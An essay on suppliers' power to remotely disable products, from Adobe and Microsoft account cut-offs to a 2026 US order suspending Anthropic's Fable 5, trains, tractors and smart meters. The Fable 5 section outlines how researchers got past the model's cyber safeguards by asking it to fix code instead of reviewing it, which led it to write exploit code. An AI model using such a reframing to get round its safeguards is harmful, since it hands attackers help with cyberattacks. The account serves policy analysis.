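In August 2019, President Trump signed an order freezing the Venezuelan government's property in the United States and barring most dealings with that government. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, interpreted the order very broadly and concluded that it had to stop serving everyone in Venezuela. In early October, it told users there that it would deactivate their accounts on 28 October, and at first it said that the order also ruled out refunds.

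Adobe soon agreed to refund customers who had bought from it directly. On the day of the deadline, it announced that the US government had given it a licence to keep serving Venezuela. The three weeks' notice had given customers time to download their files and Adobe time to ask for the licence.

The facts are harder to establish in the case of the International Criminal Court. In February 2025, the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May, the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself.

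Microsoft's statement confirms that Khan lost his account but does not make clear who closed it. The court might have closed it itself to protect everyone else's access. Either way, the court responded by planning to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative developed for Germany's public administration, the German press reported in October 2025.

On 18 July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara because of the sanctions, and Nayara's staff lost their email. Neither India nor the United States, where Microsoft is based, had sanctioned the refiner.

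Nayara complained to the Delhi High Court that Microsoft had suspended its services without notice and blocked access to its own data, even though its licences were fully paid. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the court ruled. The EU sanctions were still in force, which suggests that Microsoft had never been clearly obliged to suspend the services. Its initial caution is understandable, though, because it does a great deal of business in the EU.

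No government is publicly known to have told Adobe or Microsoft to switch off a particular account in these cases. The restrictions targeted a government, an official and a refiner, and someone else had to decide how they applied to software. The Commerce Department was much more direct with Anthropic.

### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

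Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, drew this account from several news reports and noted that it was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. Amazon sells Anthropic's models and has invested heavily in the company, so it stood to lose from a suspension, though it also develops its own models. Officials had security experts check Amazon's claims before acting, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

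Other explanations circulated at first. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* linked the order to a method for bypassing the safeguards, posted on X on 10 June. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers had reported "substantial progress" towards a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. The best available account is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which was published after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and which attributed the order to Amazon's report.

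The method was simple, though it took several steps and some manual work. Forrester's *Total Recall* cites the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who said that Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request to review code for security issues but not a request to fix the code. According to Anthropic, the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

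### How dangerous was the flaw?

Anthropic said the method gave attackers nothing new. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also write the same demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not deny them this ability. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but other researchers with the Amazon report could repeat them.

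The British findings are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's testing team, wrote that the team took only a few hours to develop a method that extracted malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the method sometimes worked for several steps of a malicious task in which the model used software tools. Yet Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypasses disclosed to it as either benign or minor. The company could still correctly say that nobody had found a universal bypass, because Davies had reported only progress towards one.

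Officials did not publicly claim that anyone had used the flaw to cause damage. Nolan reports that Semafor cited unnamed sources who said the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's method, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

Some critics suspected another motive. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was legal warfare against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, denied any connection with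 the Pentagon dispute. The government lifted the controls soon after Anthropic blocked Amazon's method, which fits Sacks's account, but he did not explain why such a narrow flaw called for an immediate order.

### How much notice Anthropic had

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had addressed it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Lutnick invoked national security authorities but, by Anthropic's account, gave no specific details of the concern.

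An unnamed source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had not been told earlier of a national security threat. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Politico's report that Amodei had held several calls with senior officials before the order, in which he argued that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. Officials may have discussed the flaw without calling it a threat to national security, but Anthropic knew before Friday evening that the government was worried.

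Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had issued the order reluctantly after he refused. White House officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence and called the order a misunderstanding. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

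Both sides' accounts of the day may be accurate, since officials could have spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic and then set a very short deadline. The difference hardly matters to customers, because nobody warned them.

### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An internet address shows roughly where someone is, and a payment card shows which bank issued it, but neither proves citizenship. A single business account may also serve thousands of employees, or a program that passes on questions from the public.

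Anthropic had no record of its users' citizenship comparable to SpaceX's list of Ukrainian Starlink terminals, and it had perhaps an hour and a half to comply with the order. It could have kept the models running for the minority of customers whose nationality it could somehow establish, but a mistake would have violated the order. So it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover.

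Anthropic could prepare for a similar order by collecting proof of nationality. This would reduce the harm to American customers, but the company would have to hold identity documents for a very large number of people. It would also make it easier for the government to exclude only foreigners, and an order that did not affect American voters and businesses might meet less resistance at home.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model. The law firm advised businesses to find out which of their foreign employees could use such a model, including indirectly through internal tools, because an American company could make a "deemed export" by letting a foreign colleague use its software.

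### How the cut-off passed through the cloud companies

Many businesses used Fable 5 through companies other than Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered it on their cloud platforms, and other companies built it into their own products. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sold access through Amazon Bedrock, which keeps customers' data within AWS, and through Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). Anthropic therefore needed other companies to stop serving the models too.

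The best evidence of timing is an AWS status notice, copied by the outage-tracking site Pingoru in *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). According to the notice, Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Pingoru logged it at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, four hours and five minutes after Anthropic received the letter. Bedrock may have stopped answering requests somewhat before or after the notice appeared.

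If the 90-minute deadline ran from when the letter arrived, it expired at 6:51 p.m., more than two and a half hours before Amazon's notice. Either Amazon cut off access before announcing it, or the deadline applied only to Anthropic's own services, or the cut-off was late. In any case, Bedrock customers learned from the notice that they were losing the models, and they had no time to prepare.

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, also suspended Fable 5 on 12 June. In a note added to its launch announcement, GitHub (2026) said the suspension covered every version of Copilot, its coding assistant, and apologised for the disruption. Two days later, The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reported that Microsoft's Foundry platform had lost the model at the same time as the others, but did not give the hour.

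Google had launched Fable 5 on its platform on 9 June (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Claude Fable 5*). It must also have ended access, because Anthropic later named Google Cloud among the platforms where it would restore the model. When Google ended access is less clear.

Hosting the model in Europe did not protect customers from being cut off. Before the order, Bedrock had listed Fable 5 in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, according to Classmethod's *利用再開された「Claude Fable 5」をAmazon Bedrockで検証してみた* (2026). Amazon's notice covered both regions. Mondaq makes the same point about Britain, where a local data centre may help a company comply with data protection law but does not stop a supplier from connecting to it and shutting the service down.

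A cloud company can refuse requests for one model and leave the rest alone. Anthropic's other Claude models stayed available throughout, and on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended, Microsoft announced the general availability of Claude in Foundry. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) contrasted the announcement with Anthropic's troubles. Apple's revocation of Facebook's certificate was much less selective, because it also stopped harmless apps.

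### What customers lost

Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure probably includes everyone who could have chosen Fable 5, since the model had been on sale for only three days. Companies that subscribed to GitHub Copilot, for example, did not have it unless an administrator switched it on. There is no reliable public figure for how many businesses depended on Fable 5 or how much money they lost.

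The State of AI reported that running Fable 5 sessions began to fail and that new requests fell back to another model. This is a single report, but it is plausible. Anthropic and Microsoft had both promoted Fable 5 for long coding projects, and a developer who lost access partway through one would have had to continue with a different model or start again.

If a company's software silently falls back to a weaker model, staff may not notice that the quality of its work has changed. Greenberg Traurig warned that a replacement might need its own review, because a company may have promised customers to use a particular model or handle their data in a particular way. It also recommended keeping a record of when access ended and which model took over.

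Most customers probably suffered little disruption because they could return to Claude Opus 4.8, which they had been able to use the week before. A suspension of all Anthropic's models, or of one that businesses had relied on for a year, would have been far more serious. Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy firm that uses an AI agent to take on new clients. The firm might cope without the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous.

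Few customers could expect compensation under Anthropic's standard terms, whereas buyers of the deleted Kindle books had at least got their money back.

### How access returned

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore it to a group of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. Anthropic and the government could name these organisations individually, which they could not do with the public. The organisations may well employ foreigners too, and it is unclear how they were to keep those employees from using the model.

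The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July and promised to bring it back on the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Bedrock customers hardly had to wait, as a developer at Classmethod, a Japanese technology company, tested the model there successfully at 3:50 p.m. Japan time on 1 July (2:50 a.m. in Washington). By then Amazon listed the model in five regions, including Ireland and Tokyo. GitHub said the same day that Fable 5 was available again in Copilot, in a message reproduced by TraeAI (2026).

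When access to Claude Fable 5 returned, the cloud company Vercel told customers that the model was the same but that its classifiers had changed and might block some routine coding and debugging (Zheng, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*). Anthropic said its new classifier stopped Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases but flagged harmless requests more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic was right that Amazon's method allowed only routine defensive work, customers lost some useful help for a small gain in security.

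### What the government got in return

In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, took these terms from Reuters, which had seen the letter. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments. The Financial Times' account, cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), agrees on the first condition.

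Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with them. It will also provide computing power for government testing and notify officials of significant bypasses of its safeguards. Anthropic presented much of this as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. It may have been willing to do some of this anyway, but it announced the commitments on the day the government lifted the order.

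The conditions reach well beyond the flaw that Amazon found, which Anthropic could fix with a new classifier. They include commitments on future models that have no stated end. The government also gains leverage from the possibility of another order, even if it never issues one. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government that could turn off the company's models whenever it liked.

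A government that has shown it will withdraw a model after release can probably get more from other developers by asking beforehand. An administration official told Axios that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release. On 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for this, in which developers could offer the government a model up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not consider the process quite optimal.

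Anthropic wanted common rules for the whole industry, so it began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating how severe a bypass is. The scale is based on four questions: how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's method would score low on at least the first question. But the scale does not bind the Commerce Department, which could still act on a bypass that scored low.

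### Reactions in Europe and Britain

European politicians treated the suspension as a warning about dependence on the United States. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called it a "wake-up call". In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 before it was suspended, though Nolan reports no figures from him. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain for putting AI safety regulation ahead of building its own capacity. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch", according to Sobhan.

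The four named politicians made statements, but none announced a cancelled contract or a new purchase. The Fable 5 suspension may have added to support for European AI, but governments had been discussing such support for years, so later spending on it would not by itself be strong evidence that the suspension had an effect. The International Criminal Court responded more concretely to a cut-off, reportedly changing its office software after its prosecutor lost access to his email.

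In an article on Mondaq, a law firm argues that after the suspension, British companies subject to operational resilience rules must now treat the loss of an AI service as foreseeable, and that regulators could penalise those that do not. This is the firm's interpretation of existing rules, not a new policy.

European governments also have some powers of this kind. Britain's Export Control Act 2002 does not mention AI but could cover it, and one MP has proposed a separate power to order a shutdown. The EU's AI Act lets authorities order the withdrawal of a high-risk AI system in certain circumstances. Mondaq notes that it is unclear how authorities would enforce such an order against a system hosted outside the EU. Microsoft's suspension of service to Nayara suggests that an American supplier with enough business in Europe might comply anyway.

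## How do customers escape a supplier's control?

The International Criminal Court reportedly planned to change its office software after its prosecutor lost his Microsoft email account. Changing suppliers is usually the most expensive way to escape a kill switch, so the table lists it after four other methods.

| Method | What it defeats | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the connection | Remote commands | Expiring permissions and other locks that need no message |
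| Replacing the software | Remote commands, expiring permissions and revocation | Dependence on the supplier for parts, data and hosted services |
| Keeping a copy or spare | Any form, if the spare does not depend on the same supplier | The loss of the original |
| Contractual control | Whatever the supplier agrees to give up | Government orders, which override the contract |
| Buying elsewhere | Any form available to the old supplier | Any kill switch the new supplier has |

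The first two methods don't help customers of a hosted AI model, because they can reach the model only through the supplier's connection.

### Cutting the connection

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested whether the makers of its electric buses could interfere with them. It put two buses in a disused mine to cut them off from mobile networks. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL. One test took place on 14 August in Sandvika, near Oslo, according to a photograph published by Newsday.

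According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card. Yutong used this access for software updates and diagnostics. But the connection also led to the system that controls the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. In *Lion Cage*, the testers' presentation, Indstøy and Tjomsland concluded that Yutong could change, disable or destroy the software on its bus, and that VDL had effectively isolated the critical functions on its bus.

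The test showed that Yutong had access to the bus, but there is no report that anyone used that access to stop it. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) criticised a German outlet for claiming the test had shown 850 buses could be stopped from China. Yutong says remote control of its buses is technically impossible, according to The Straits Times' *China's bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*. This claim is hard to reconcile with the testers' findings, unless the bus has a safeguard they missed.

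Yutong also points to a September 2026 audit by the accountancy firm EY for Movia, a Danish transit agency. Yutong received top marks on several measures, including compliance with United Nations standards for cybersecurity and software updates. But a manufacturer can manage its updates well and still be able to send a harmful one. Indstøy and Tjomsland also object that this kind of certification examines a manufacturer's processes without testing the finished vehicle.

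Ruter could have isolated the Yutong bus fairly easily, because the bus's critical systems had only one external connection. Instead, Ruter chose to delay incoming signals so that it could examine updates before they reached the bus. Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security* (2026) says these mechanisms are now in place.

Ruter had good reason to keep the connection. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, describe remote updates as a great advantage because they let a manufacturer correct faults quickly without taking a bus out of service. A customer who cuts the connection loses these updates and the remote diagnostics that help a workshop find faults. Cutting it also closes that route to outside attackers, which reduces the need for some security fixes. But attackers may still get in through Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, and any weaknesses there will remain until somebody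 updates the bus by hand.

Delaying updates gives an operator time to notice a harmful one, but it also delays security fixes. If an operator holds every update for 14 days, for example, a fix for a weakness that attackers are already exploiting arrives two weeks late. Breivik and Tjomsland add that manufacturers encrypt their updates, so an operator may know that one has arrived without being able to tell what it will do.

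After the test, some people in Norway suggested removing the SIM card. Breivik and Tjomsland replied that nobody had demonstrated this in the mine. The testers had only proposed disconnecting the whole communications module, and planned to test such measures in autumn 2026. A bus may also contain an electronic SIM built into a chip, which would be difficult to find. Isolating a bus will become harder as manufacturers connect cameras and driver assistance to the systems that steer and brake, and Indstøy and Tjomsland expect it to become impossible.

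A large operator can pay specialists to work all this out, but the owner of a small solar farm probably can't. Lithuania addressed this by law in November 2024, when its parliament barred manufacturers from countries it regards as security threats, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. The rule applied to new installations from May 2025, and owners of existing ones had a further year to comply. They may keep their Chinese equipment, but they need another way to manage and update it. The threshold exempts most household solar systems, whose owners would find compliance hardest, but a manufacturer could still disturb the grid by switching off thousands of these small systems at once.

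### Replacing or altering the software

Cutting the connection does not disable a lock that works without a message from outside. Several Polish railway companies had trains with such a lock, Newag's Impuls model, which often would not start after maintenance at independent workshops. One workshop, SPS, hired the security specialists Dragon Sector to find out why.

The specialists copied the software from the trains' on-board controllers and decompiled it, which means turning machine code back into a form that people can read. Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, describes three kinds of trigger they found:

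- a train had stood still for more than 21 days;
- its GPS position was within certain areas, which covered independent workshops;
- the date was 21 November or 21 December.

The dates applied to a single train, number 31WE-015, which unlocked itself on the first day of the following month. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021. These locks resemble an expiring permission because the train stops without anyone sending an order. However, just waiting in a workshop for parts could trigger one.

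Dragon Sector released most of the trains by changing settings stored in the controller's memory. It did not change the program, because the trains would then have needed full recertification before they could carry passengers. The date lock on 31WE-015 was in the program, so Dragon Sector did not fix that train. A customer who replaces a train's software may therefore escape the manufacturer's control but be unable to run the train legally.

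Newag denies installing the locks. In December 2023, it suggested that competitors had tampered with the software, and its spokesman later cited a theory that SPS's hackers had made the trains "go crazy". But in its lawsuit against the hackers, Newag stated that they had not installed any modified software. This rules out the hackers but does not prove that Newag was responsible. Woźniak openly sides with the hackers, but Poland's national computer emergency team also found their conclusions trustworthy.

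Copyright warnings on the driver's display strengthen the case against Newag. The company said that the warnings had appeared while the hackers were working on the trains. They seem to have appeared when a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days, the same condition that triggered one of the locks, although a separate computer ran the display. Newag said that it did not know what triggered the warnings because it had not written them.

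American farmers altered John Deere's software mainly to repair their own tractors. Vice's *Why American Farmers Are Hacking Their Tractors With Ukrainian Firmware*, published in 2017, reported that they used versions cracked in Eastern Europe and sold on invitation-only forums. Danny Kluthe, a Nebraska hog farmer, told state legislators that farmers whose machines broke down at a busy time probably could not wait for a dealer.

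The tools were cheap for someone with a tractor worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. TechPowerUp's *Jailbreaking American Tractors with Ukrainian Firmware* (2017) lists a $99 program that generated keys to validate parts, a $499 program that got past John Deere's encryption, and cables for about $80, or about $678 in total. But farmers who used them would lose the manufacturer's warranty, according to INCIBE's *American farmers install Ukrainian firmware on their tractors* (2017). They also had to trust software from strangers, who could have hidden their own kill switch in it.

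In August 2022, a researcher known as Sick Codes demonstrated a jailbreak of John Deere touchscreen consoles at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. By posing as a certified dealer, he first got the logs that dealers use to diagnose faults from two widely used models, the 2630 and the 4240, The Drive reported. He then soldered small processors to the circuit board and gained full control of the console's computer. The work took many months, according to Fierce Sensors' *Sick Codes jailbreaks tractor at DefCon in right-to-repair move*.

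Sick Codes had worked on consoles removed from their machines, so the demonstration did not show that a farmer could free a whole tractor. iFixit's *Playing Doom on a John Deere (And Why It Matters)* said that this was a long way from running a combine on independent software. Precision Farming Dealer reassured dealers that nobody could do it remotely. That made the method less dangerous if an attacker used it, but also less convenient for farmers, who would have to open each console.

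Security fixes can also take away a customer's means of escape. Sick Codes had reported other weaknesses the year before, and John Deere used his work to close some of them. Jalopnik's *New Jailbreak Code For John Deere Is Here To "Liberate The Tractors"* reports that some farmers were angry with him because they had relied on these loopholes to get into their own machines. John Deere does not support a right to modify its embedded software, citing safety, emissions and engine performance. It said fewer than 2 per cent of repairs involved such software. The Autopian replied that farmers wanted to restore normal operation and could not get all the diagnostic tools they needed.

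### Is it legal to break the lock?

Since 1998, American copyright law has banned people from breaking digital locks on software, even on machines they own. The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions. One adopted in 2015 lets owners of cars, commercial vehicles and farm machinery break the lock for "diagnosis, repair, or lawful modification of a vehicle function", provided the vehicle still meets emissions rules. INCIBE called the farmers' practice completely legal, but The Security Ledger's *Hobbled by DMCA, Farmers are jail breaking Tractors* (2017) called it an open question whether the exemption covered downloading cracked software.

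The Librarian renewed the exemption in October 2024 for another three years. Since 2018, owners have also been allowed to have someone else do the work. But the exemptions do not lift a separate ban on selling tools for breaking locks. A farmer may therefore break the lock on his own tractor, but a company takes a risk if it sells him a tool for doing so, and few farmers could develop one themselves.

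Right-to-repair laws put the obligation on the manufacturer instead. In 2023, Colorado became the first US state to require makers of farm equipment to give owners and independent repairers the parts, tools and documents they need for repairs. A European Union directive, which applies from 31 July 2026, restricts manufacturers' use of software to obstruct repairs, but it covers only listed consumer goods, such as phones and washing machines, not trains or tractors.

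John Deere's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission gives American farmers access to dealers' software capabilities, so they have less need for cracked tools and are less vulnerable if a dealer refuses to help. But John Deere still writes the software and can reach the machines over the network, so the settlement does little to protect farmers against a remote command.

The central question in the Polish case is whether a customer's specialists may study the software at all. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that Newag sued Dragon Sector and SPS in a Warsaw court for defamation and copyright infringement. Newag demands nearly 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million) in the copyright suit.

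The EU's Court of Justice has ruled, in a case about the company Top System, that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, including by disabling a function that stops it working properly. Newag argues that the specialists only changed a stored value, so they corrected no error and had no need to decompile anything. Woźniak answers that they could not have known which value to change without understanding the program. His answer is technically persuasive, but the court hearing the dispute has to decide what counts as correcting an error.

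The first hearing took place on 28 August 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request to hold the trial in private. No ruling appears to have been reported since. Even if the specialists win, the prospect of years in court may deter other workshops from hiring people like them.

### Keeping a copy or a spare

A customer's own data is usually the easiest thing to copy. Adobe gave its customers in Venezuela three weeks to download their files, whereas the refiner Nayara complained that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data. A business that keeps regular backups elsewhere still has its data if a supplier cuts it off without notice, though it needs a program that can read the files.

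Copying the program is harder. Some business customers use escrow, in which the supplier deposits its source code with a third party, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Escrow protects customers against withdrawal of support only if they have engineers who can maintain the code. It may not help after a government order, unless the agreement lists such an order as a reason for release and the law allows the third party to release the code.

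Customers who buy physical machines can limit a supplier's control by running a mixed fleet. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo* reports that 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses were made in China. If all 305 stopped at once, Ruter would still have 1,096 buses, or 78 per cent of its fleet. It would have to cut services, but it could probably keep its most important routes running.

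A second supplier helps only if the same event can't disable both. Ruter's Chinese buses come from BYD and Yutong. That protects Ruter if one manufacturer goes bankrupt, but not if the Chinese government orders both to end support. A mixed fleet also costs more to run, because the workshops need two sets of parts and mechanics trained on both makes. Large operators can afford this, but a farmer is unlikely to buy a second combine from a different manufacturer in case the first one locks.

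### Bargaining for control

Israel obtained the right to run its F-35s outside the shared American network, but few customers have that much influence, and it is greatest before they sign a contract. Ruter is therefore putting stricter security requirements into future tenders and working with the authorities on national rules. Its communications director, Elisabeth Skarsbø Moen, expects those rules to be ready for the next round of bids (Viseth, 2026, *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa*).

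Woźniak proposes that public bodies buy equipment only if its software comes under a free licence with published source code. Failing that, they should at least receive the source code, full documentation and explicit permission to modify the software, including through contractors. Such a clause would have removed most of Newag's copyright claim. But the trains would still have needed recertification, and suppliers would probably charge more to give up their profitable control over maintenance.

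A customer can also specify a product that its maker can't access remotely. Singapore's transport authority said in late 2025 that its existing Yutong buses did not support over-the-air updates and could not be controlled remotely. This protects the customer more reliably than a maker's promise not to use a connection, because the customer can have an engineer check that no connection exists.

Such checks matter because a supplier's promises about data may not be kept. Yutong says it stores data from its European buses in Germany and that nobody can view it without the customer's authorisation. But Viseth reports that in Ruter's test, data intended for storage in Germany also ended up in China. A transport company can pay for such a test, but someone buying a single phone or tractor has to rely on regulators, researchers or other customers to run one.

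### Buying elsewhere

In August 2026, Norway's government proposed limiting public purchases of buses from countries with which it has no security cooperation, which in practice means China. Such countries supplied 41 per cent of newly registered buses in 2024 and 65 per cent in 2025, according to Bussmagasinet's *Norge* (2026). Their buses made up 19 per cent of those on the road, but the government expected that share to reach 60 per cent by 2033 if it did nothing.

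The Norwegian government stressed that there was no proof of malicious Chinese interference, as Világgazdaság's *Erre jobb, ha figyel Magyarország* (2026) reports. It worried that an export ban, a parts shortage, a cyberattack or the end of a service could stop much of the bus fleet at once. Norway also expects to use buses to evacuate civilians and move troops in a war.

Norway's transport ministry acknowledged that strict environmental requirements had contributed to the growing share of such buses. It therefore proposed an exemption from the zero-emission rule where security required it, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). Public buyers could then choose diesel if suitable electric buses were unavailable or too expensive. The consultation closed on 19 November 2026.

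Diesel buses would reduce Norway's reliance on Chinese suppliers but not its exposure to kill switches in general. Breivik and Tjomsland point out that modern vehicles depend on software whatever their fuel. A new diesel bus with remote updates could be easier for its manufacturer to disable than the VDL electric bus in the mine. The proposal makes more sense as protection in a conflict with China, when a European manufacturer would be less likely than a Chinese one to disable Norway's buses.

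Movia calculated in August 2025 that avoiding Chinese electric buses would cost it an extra 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year, The Straits Times reports. Movia also mentioned late deliveries from European suppliers and better battery warranties from Chinese ones. Buyers may face legal limits too. Movia was investigating whether it was allowed to set requirements about where buses came from, according to a document from Region Hovedstaden, the Danish capital region. The same document says several Swedish transport companies reject Chinese electric buses.

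Ruter had mostly bought Chinese electric buses in recent years because European ones were hard to obtain. Moen said that European manufacturers expected the market to work better within two to five years. Akershus has postponed its switch to electric buses by three years because the buses are too heavy for some local roads, and the delay may give those manufacturers time to catch up. Meanwhile, Oslo had another 76 Chinese buses on order in August 2026.

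A product's origin is not always obvious. BYD builds electric buses in Komárom, Hungary, using its own technology and some critical parts from China. Norway has not made clear whether its rules would treat these buses as European or Chinese.

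## Can an off switch be hijacked or misused, and who pays?

Norway's proposal would limit buses from countries it does not trust, but others besides the manufacturer could use its off switch. Someone might steal the company's passwords, bribe an employee or force the company to act. Cory Doctorow, a writer who campaigns against software locks, drew this lesson from the tractors locked after the looting in Melitopol. In *Podcasting "About Those Killswitched Ukrainian Tractors"* (Pluralistic, 2022), he warned that anyone who could "pressure, hack, or convince John Deere" could disable any of its tractors anywhere. Russian hackers, for example, might attack Ukraine's whole farming sector this way.

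Saying that any tractor can be locked remotely is too strong, because a tractor with no connection can't receive the command. But the argument holds even if the dealer locked the Melitopol machines without John Deere's help. A company that can lock one connected machine can probably lock most of the others.

Doctorow also mentioned car dealers and linked to a case from Austin, Texas, in early 2010. A dealership had fitted its customers' cars with remote starter-interrupt devices. According to the police, a former employee logged in with a colleague's account and disabled more than 100 cars. The trouble lasted several days, until the dealership reset its staff's passwords.

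### An off switch in every electricity meter

In 2010, two Cambridge researchers considered what a similar attack could do to a country's electricity supply. Britain was planning to replace its 47 million meters with smart meters that energy companies could turn off remotely. According to *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a post on the researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, the companies wanted this power so they could move customers who didn't pay their bills to prepayment without going to court.

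*Who controls the off switch?*, a paper by Anderson and Fuloria, describes the worst case. An attacker takes over the central system that controls electricity meters and orders all of them to cut the power. He then orders them to replace their cryptographic keys with ones the energy companies don't have, so the companies can't turn the meters back on. Electricians and householders have to bypass the meters by hand, some homes go without power for weeks, and replacing the meters takes years. People die from cold, failed medical equipment or contact with live wires.

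This was a scenario, but researchers have since found real weaknesses in systems that control solar power. Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* reports flaws in the platforms that Solarman and Deye use to manage solar installations with a combined capacity of 195 gigawatts, about a fifth of the world's solar output.

The European Solar Manufacturing Council estimates that more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity depends on Chinese-made inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. The council represents European manufacturers, who would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors. Experts told Reuters, in a report carried by TechCentral, that control over 3 to 4 gigawatts could disrupt electricity supplies widely in Europe. If both figures are right, an attacker would need to control only about 2 per cent of this solar capacity to cause such disruption.

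### What each safeguard leaves exposed

Signed commands stop an outsider who can reach the meter but does not have the energy company's secret key. Someone who steals the key, or an employee whose job is to sign commands, can still misuse the switch. The usual reply to the security objection, that suppliers can protect the switch, is therefore only partly right.

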